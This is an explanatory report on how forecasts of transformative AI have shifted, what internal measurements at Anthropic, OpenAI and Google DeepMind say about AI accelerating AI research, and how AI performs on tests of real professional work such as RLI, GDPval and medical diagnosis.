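Neither model simulates power stations or chip factories, so limits on power and chip supply enter only through the assumed growth of compute. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that growth then slows from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold by 2058. A tenfold increase takes less than two and a half years at the first rate and more than ten at the last. Kwa also assumes that the research workforce doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.

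If AI has not automated its own research by the early 2030s, the inputs therefore grow more slowly and the remaining progress takes longer. This is partly why the AI Futures Project's distributions have a long tail of late dates. Its August forecasts still used compute projections from the previous December, and Brendan Halstead, a third member of the team, had come to expect more investment than those projections allowed for.

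Data is harder to represent, and the team assumes that training data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland suspects that modelling data separately would make the dates somewhat later, at least if companies cannot rely on AI-generated data. The model also leaves out AI that designs better chips or builds the factories to make them, and including it could make the dates earlier.

### Four revisions in a year

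| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The December model gave much later dates than the one behind AI 2027. With Lifland's median settings, the arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. This milestone is slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. About two of the five years of delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding improvements and contained a bug that exaggerated AI's early contribution. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, the need for compute to run experiments added another, and revised estimates, mainly of time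 horizons, added the fifth. Very little of the delay came from AI doing worse than expected. Lifland had distrusted the old model enough to give a personal median of 2030, later than the model's output of December 2028.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed some of this. New models had kept to the faster trend in measured time horizons, so Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, a judgement based on how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6.

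In August the team moved its forecasts only slightly earlier, but it made their assumptions consistent. Some members had been allowing for governments or companies to slow AI down, and others had not. From then on, every forecast assumed that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible. The dates therefore don't apply if people decide to slow AI down, as the team wants them to.

### The November forecast

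In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Their main reason was a new report in which METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to 1.9 times its earlier pace. On that guess, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

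This effect is much larger than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on compute, which extra productivity does not supply. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the team's reconstruction of AI 2027 did not reach 1.7x until about April 2027, five months later. It adds that published data support the 1.9x figure, while the 80% share depends mostly on evidence that Anthropic withheld.

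The team then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
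| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is also the least reliable. The team ran the model with many combinations of settings, discarded the runs that did not match METR's estimate and took the median of the rest. But even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Discarding the other runs is correct if the world is on one of the model's rare fast paths, but the model may instead be wrong in some other way, which would make its fast paths unreliable too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the date became later.

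The other methods are cautious in one respect, because they mostly leave out further acceleration from automation. Most rely on measurements from Anthropic, so they are not independent. The staff reports may also be too generous.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes both the cause of the acceleration and what it implies. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more compute for experiments, a possibility METR did not rule out. Tadepalli calculates that if that compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress could be 1.24 times as fast with no increase in AI's help. A company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to give them more compute, so more compute and more help from AI are likely to occur together. Tadepalli therefore expects them to matter about equally.

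People who expect AGI late often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to TED-AI, because they think progress elsewhere will have to wait for data from other kinds of work. Tadepalli points out that METR's report contains no evidence about this, so it should not change their minds. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* also questions whether AI that excels at mathematics and coding will find most other jobs easy to learn, and suggests that the recent acceleration may be a one-time jump. These objections apply much more to the 35% to 65% for TED-AI than to the forecast for AI research.

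Even some people who expect very fast progress thought the revision went too far. thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year.

### Whether moving medians make the forecasts useless

According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for roughly human-level AI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November of that year, 2029 in 2021 and 2027 at the end of 2022. It had moved later, to 2028, when AI 2027 came out. These figures concern slightly different milestones, and the first two are inferences from other probabilities Kokotajlo gave.

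The large changes came before the end of 2020, and Kokotajlo's dates have since stayed within a few years of 2030. They have been more consistent than the quarterly announcements make them seem. But a revision of one or two years matters more when the date is only two years away. The reasons for the revisions have included a software bug, a new benchmark and one model's impressive performance. The next update will probably move the date again by a year or more, in either direction.

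The team doesn't claim much precision. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't trust this method very far, but that no other single method seemed more trustworthy. Lifland and Halstead both widened the model's forecasts or moved them later to allow for mistakes they had not found. Halstead, for example, lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland argues that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. Law school costs a lot now and pays off over a whole career, so the decision to go depends on when AI might do lawyers' work, even if the person deciding never writes down a date. That is a good reason to make an explicit estimate, but not to prefer a model with 33 settings to a rough range, unless the model has been shown to forecast better.

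Kwa notes that testing such models on past data is probably not feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of AI companies to challenge the main assumptions and compare each forecast with what happens, as economists and climate scientists do with their models. The August forecast failed its first such comparison within three months because it predicted too little acceleration.

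## Measurements inside AI companies

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, mainly because of evidence from inside Anthropic. AI companies use AI to build AI, and if that help is growing, progress will be faster than a trend fitted to past years predicts.

If a milestone is four years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025, it is two years away at twice that pace. If progress is twice as fast in the first year and four times as fast in the second, the milestone is 18 months away. A trend measured over the past 12 months already includes the help AI gave in that time, so it underestimates future progress only if that help keeps growing.

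Public tests cannot show how much AI helps its developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model reruns the code behind a published paper and checks the results. AI's success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. But a company whose AI does this well can still progress no faster than before if its researchers spend most of their time on other work. Anthropic concludes that only evidence from inside AI companies can answer the question.

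### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

At Anthropic's invitation, METR studied the company's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to passages thezvi quotes, Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, counts of code changes, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though some especially sensitive topics were off limits.

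METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The range METR gives for this estimate, 1.3 to 3, is the team's opinion, not a statistical interval, and applies only to well-specified tasks.

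Anthropic published an earlier estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty because it assumes a single set of analysis choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

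The ratio also depends on how fast Anthropic was progressing before. If its index now rises 20 points a year, up from 10.5, its progress is 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier rate had been 14 points a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the best models from all companies, it would be only 1.4 times as fast. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would support Naam's view that the company was partly catching up.

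### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. New improvements get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on compute, so doubling the pace would normally take a large increase in something else. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

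Ruling out training compute does not rule out Tadepalli's suggestion that Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute for experiments. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but do not determine how much AI contributed.

Even if the 80% guess is right, the size of AI's effect is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 for that effect assumes an overall acceleration of 1.9. It would be 1.3 with the acceleration of 1.4 that METR found for all developers, and 2.4 with 2.8, the top of the confidence interval. An effect of 1.3 would be a useful boost to research, while 2.4 would make most of the trends forecasters used in 2025 obsolete.

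AI is mainly helping Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described what they called "signs of life". As long as people have to choose the experiments and check the results, their available time limits how much AI can speed up the work. Fully autonomous research would remove much of that limit, so METR's finding about autonomy could matter more for future progress than the 1.9 figure.

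METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### What staff say about their own speed

In informal polls at Anthropic, staff who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, that is double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor.

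The second problem is a matter of arithmetic. If coding takes up a share s of a researcher's time and AI makes coding k times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding is half of a researcher's work and becomes 12 times as fast, the researcher becomes 1.8 times as fast overall. A reader commenting on a post by Kwa about Anthropic's researchers points out that even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. Researchers can partly escape this limit by choosing projects that need more code and less other work, but those may not be the most valuable projects.

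People also use AI for tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. In a METR (2026) survey on AI use at work, participants reported working three times as fast, at the median, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave lower figures than the other participants.

Surveys can also give false reassurance. In February 2026 Anthropic used one to support its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, such as its own tests of the model.

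Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes asking employees who have already thought hard about the question, rather than a representative sample. That would reduce careless answers but wouldn't help much with bias, since the people who have thought most about AI speeding up research may also be most impressed by it.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models wrote a "large majority" of the code it was adding to its products. It also said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

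The private version of the same report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

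METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further in November, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already.

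On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows either basis. Anthropic was therefore not conceding that AI had already doubled the company's pace, and the announcement adds little to METR's measurements as evidence of a doubling.

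Acting on an expected doubling in the pace of progress can give a company more time to prepare. If it waits until it has measured the doubling, it may have to strengthen its safeguards while progress is already twice as fast. But outsiders can't check an expectation, so they can't easily tell when a company should have announced one and did not.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI measures the share of research tasks that its agents finish without human help. In the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

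The rates vary by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 79% for monitoring training runs, 58% for analysis, 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Agents sometimes appear to have finished a task but leave mistakes that take people a long time to fix. The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that AI can do.

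*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the work done by AI agents at OpenAI has grown from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as valuable. That is far below the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. It is probably a better guide, because people had to weigh the agents against something else they wanted. The AI Futures Project defines its Automated Coder by the same kind of choice.

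Most of the important ideas still come from people. Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers working on the first stage of training had developed some ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another still thought people were better at choosing which ideas to pursue but was not at all sure this would last.

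### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress, according to the technology news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed the higher score to more compute and organisational investment.

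Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. The News International reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He gave no measurement, so his remark is weaker evidence than the October figures.

Both statements can be true. If improvements are becoming harder to find, progress should slow unless researchers get more done, so AI's help may be keeping the trend steady. A constant rate of progress shows that AI has not produced an acceleration, but not how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

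### Whether the three companies disagree

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, studied by METR | Growth of its capability index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast |
| OpenAI | Growth of its capability index since August 2025 | 16.4 points a year, against Epoch AI's 14 for all companies since late 2024 |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish unaided, March to October 2026 | From 23% to 46% |
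| Google DeepMind | Growth of its capability index | Steady |

OpenAI's success rate doubled, but its research didn't necessarily become twice as fast. The companies' capability indices are easier to compare. OpenAI's is rising about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's general trend, Google DeepMind's hasn't accelerated, and Anthropic's is rising nearly twice as fast as before. Each company uses its own version of the index and a different starting point, so some of the difference may come from how they measure.

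Some effects of AI's help may not have appeared yet, because a model's score reflects work that researchers did months earlier, when they used agents much less. If AI's help has grown as quickly as OpenAI's usage figures suggest, the indices at OpenAI and Google DeepMind should start to rise faster in 2027. If they don't, then probably either the extra AI labour is going into less valuable work or other bottlenecks are offsetting it.

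METR says the estimate could exaggerate Anthropic's real improvement, partly because the index focuses on easily checked tasks. Scores on the company's benchmarks are also close to the maximum. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and that some growth rates have recently increased further.

The three companies' results are consistent with AI speeding up research moderately at all of them, and more at Anthropic. They do not support the assumption that every leading company is now progressing twice as fast. Applying Anthropic's figure of 1.9 to the whole industry requires a further reason to expect similar gains at the other companies.

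### What outsiders can check

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removal but could not publish the evidence. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Members of its team also disagreed with one another. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, especially for the 80% figure, and cannot know whether they would have interpreted the evidence differently.

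Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable if AI really is accelerating research, but it also means the public will see less of the evidence as it gets stronger.

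METR is more independent than the companies, but not fully independent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Bot Mutiny adds that one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

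The companies have commercial reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors may value a company more highly if its progress is accelerating. But crossing a threshold in its own safety policy can bring extra obligations and unwelcome attention, which gives it a reason to report a figure just under two. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have similar mixed motives, so it is hard to correct any company's figures by assuming that it always exaggerates.

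OpenAI has called on AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Naam wants Anthropic to release data as detailed as OpenAI's, and thezvi wants the US Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Companies would be much easier to compare if they published the same few measures on the same dates: growth on a shared index, compute for training and for experiments, and the share of research tasks that agents complete. A company could publish these figures without revealing the techniques behind them, although METR's experience suggests that Anthropic would consider some of them too sensitive.

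## Tests of AI on real work

One way to test whether AI can do most people's work is to give it jobs that people were paid to do and have people judge the results. This is more direct evidence than capability indices or faster research. In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. By November 2026 the best model completed 40%.

### Freelance projects

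The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for pay (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). To build it, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI advertised on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and bought past work from experienced people there, along with the instructions and files needed for each project. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours.

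Many of the projects involve design, video, audio or 3D modelling. For one, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of earbuds with five animations of their features (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an Epoch AI review).

An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as a freelancer. Three people then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if most of them think that its work meets the instructions at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

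| Date | Best model | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The latest score, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, is equivalent to 99 of the 240 projects, or about 41%. If the projects are a fair sample of similar work, luck in choosing them could shift that score by about six percentage points either way, far too little to explain the rise. Other models score much lower, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

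Some of the rise came from giving agents more resources. The first agents had one hour per project, little relevant software and, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a budget of $30. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 to $150. A second agent also criticised each product until it approved it or the money ran out. But newer models probably account for most of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the time limit and software.

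The scores also depend on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older AI models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.3%. To check a 3D model properly, a judge has to open it in the right program and look around, which AI agents are still bad at.

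Human judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each project, a short time for work that may have taken days. They agreed with each other 94% of the time in 2025, but nearly every project failed, and two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI produced more complex work.

### What the failures look like

The failures in 2025 were often crude. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the products, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some products had more than one of these problems. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next.

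By July 2026 many failures were harder to spot. Fable 5's picture of a redesigned engagement ring was much better than those from earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely modelled. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was misshapen and had no surface detail. The Center for AI Safety showed three pieces of Fable 5's work and thought a client would reject all of them.

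Fable 5.2 has since more than doubled Fable 5's score. The best account of its weaknesses comes from the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick, who describes his own trials of the model in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course from 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game. It also wrote a research paper that was better than Mollick would expect from second-year doctoral students, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

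Fable 5.2 fixed the problems with the course within minutes once Mollick pointed them out, but it had not found any of them itself. These are one person's impressions, and he was not using RLI projects. If they are typical, the model can do much of the work but still needs someone who can tell when the result is bad.

A longer time horizon on METR's software tasks doesn't show how soon AI will be able to do a given kind of design or audio work. On RLI, unlike on METR's tasks, success does not fall as projects get longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

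### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of jobs than RLI, with tidier tasks. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

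For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's product with a professional's without being told which is which. They spend more than an hour on each comparison, and AI passes if they judge its product at least as good. The experts could sometimes guess the source, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so many comparisons must have been close or a matter of taste.

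The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. That score is ten months old, and newer models probably do better.

In the same month the best RLI score was 4%. Most GDPval tasks call for research and writing, and the instructions contain everything the AI needs, whereas most RLI projects produce visual or audio work. A third test, APEX-Agents, sets tasks from banking, consulting and law among irrelevant files. The best score on it was 30%, although its designers meant the tasks to be hard for AI. A single figure for how much professional work AI can do therefore depends heavily on which tasks the testers picked.

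GDPval also leaves out the work of finding out what a client or manager wants, which is often a difficult part of office jobs. The models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. The pass rate counts all losses equally, whether the cause was a clumsy slide or a wrong calculation. But many of the early failures were avoidable. GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting, and a prompt telling it to check its work carefully raised its pass rate by five percentage points.

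### Programmers with and without AI

An AI that cannot do a whole job may still make the person doing it faster. METR tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects with which they had an average of five years' experience. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI.

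The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. They were wrong even about whether AI had sped up work they had just done, which is a strong reason to discount the speed-ups that AI companies' staff report in polls.

The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their code very well. The study may also have left out some of the tasks where AI helped most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

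This problem got worse when METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut working time by 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. A saving in time converts to a speed-up as follows:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of time saved)

The results are speedups of about 1.2x for the returning programmers and 1.04x for the new ones, the figures that the AI Futures Project considered for its model. Both are consistent with AI making no difference, since the confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

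METR thinks both estimates are probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

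METR is changing the design because trials like this get harder to run as people come to rely on AI. The refusals show that programmers value AI, but not that it makes them much faster, since programmers in the first trial valued it even while it slowed them down.

A simple calculation shows how AI can pass many tests and still save little time. Let h be the time a person needs to do a task alone, r the time they need to instruct the AI and check its work, and p the chance that the work is good enough. If the person tries AI once and does the task alone when it fails, then on average

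time with AI = r + (1 − p) × h

AI saves time only if the time spent on its attempt is less than its chance of success multiplied by the time the person would need alone. With an hour of checking and GDPval's original pass rate of 47.6%, a seven-hour task takes 4.7 hours on average, which makes the person 1.5 times as fast. A programmer who could fix a bug in an hour, but spends 40 minutes on an AI attempt with a 50% chance of success, needs 70 minutes on average, 10 more than without AI. The calculation assumes that people always recognise bad work and that a failed attempt is useless, neither of which is quite true. But it suggests why AI would help least with short tasks in code the programmer already knows, which is where METR found the slowdown.

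### Medical diagnosis

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents discuss a case as a panel of doctors might. The system starts with the patient's first complaint, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis. The patients are simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes a test in which a language model has the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for.

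IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors, who could look things up, got 36.1% right. On 325 cases from emergency departments, the system got 80.3% right and the doctors 46.8%. The tests the system ordered would have cost between a third and half as much as the doctors' tests.

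The doctors were at a disadvantage on the journal's cases. Specialists or teams usually handle cases that hard, but the study included neither, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The models may also have seen some of the published cases in training. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and on those the system's lead was smaller but still very large, at 34 percentage points instead of 47.

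Most of the accuracy came from the underlying general-purpose model. GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right. The panel added only about four percentage points, though it also cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 a case. The study is more relevant to human-level general AI than a study of a narrow medical program would be, because the same model can also write software and draft contracts.

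Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on a separate study, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients the hospital had already treated. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients at stages from arrival to admission.

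A model that works from records relies on what doctors and nurses chose to ask, examine and write down. Microsoft plans to test its system at Beth Israel alongside the normal care of patients who consent. Even a good result would cover only one part of a doctor's job, just as reading scans is only one part of a radiologist's job.

### Robots

Some definitions of human-level AI include physical work, which the tests above leave out. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, robots still struggle in places that nobody has arranged to suit them. The main exception is self-driving cars, which operate on a mass scale and have promising early safety records. Driving is skilled physical work that many people do for a living, but companies spent years developing AI for that one task, so success at driving doesn't show that AI can quickly learn other physical jobs.

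General-purpose models have recently become much better at controlling robots. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which a model uses camera images to move a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Fable 5.2 also controlled real robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, and Anthropic says it can also do tasks it was not explicitly trained for.

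People who expect AGI to arrive late often cite robotics as a reason, and these results weaken that argument somewhat. If a model trained mainly for other things can learn to control a robot, physical work may not need decades of separate research. But RoboDojo does not compare the model with a person, and because its robots are simulated, it does not test whether they would wear out or injure someone. A robot plumber would also need a body that is strong, dexterous and cheap enough to compete with a human plumber. The robot results are too far from paid work to support a predicted arrival date for AGI under any definition that includes physical jobs.

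### From tasks to jobs

| Test | Where the tasks came from | What counts as matching a professional | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | Freelancers' past projects | A reasonable client would accept the product, and it meets the instructions as well as the freelancer's | 41.3% |
| GDPval | Experts in 44 mostly digital occupations | Another expert ranks the product as equal or better | 74% (February 2026) |
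| METR's second trial | Programmers' own upcoming tasks | No such standard: the trial measures time saved | 4% to 18% less time |
| MAI-DxO | Published hard cases and emergency records | The system names the right diagnosis at least as often as doctors | 83% against 36%, and 80% against 47% |
| RoboDojo | A simulated robot | No comparison with people | 64.9% |

An RLI score of 41.3% is the share of projects that AI passed, not the share of freelancers it could replace. AI could get that score by passing every project of some kinds and none of the others, in which case some freelancers could lose all their work. It could also get it by passing 41.3% of every kind, in which case clients would have to check everything and would still need a person for most projects in each field. In 2025 the successes were concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as audio editing, logos and simple data visualisations.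 The 2.5% of projects that Manus passed were also cheaper than average, accounting for only 1.2% of the total price.

The tests also leave out much of what people do at work. RLI excludes projects that need a team, conversation with a client, or a long wait to see the result, which rules out tutoring and project management. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. GDPval excludes tasks that require specialised company software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. If tasks like GDPval's take up half of an employee's time and AI can do 74% of them, it can do 37% of the job, and someone still has to check the results.

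Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores high on tests of real work to change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports early data on freelancing that show a shift in what clients want, including larger budgets for AI-related projects.

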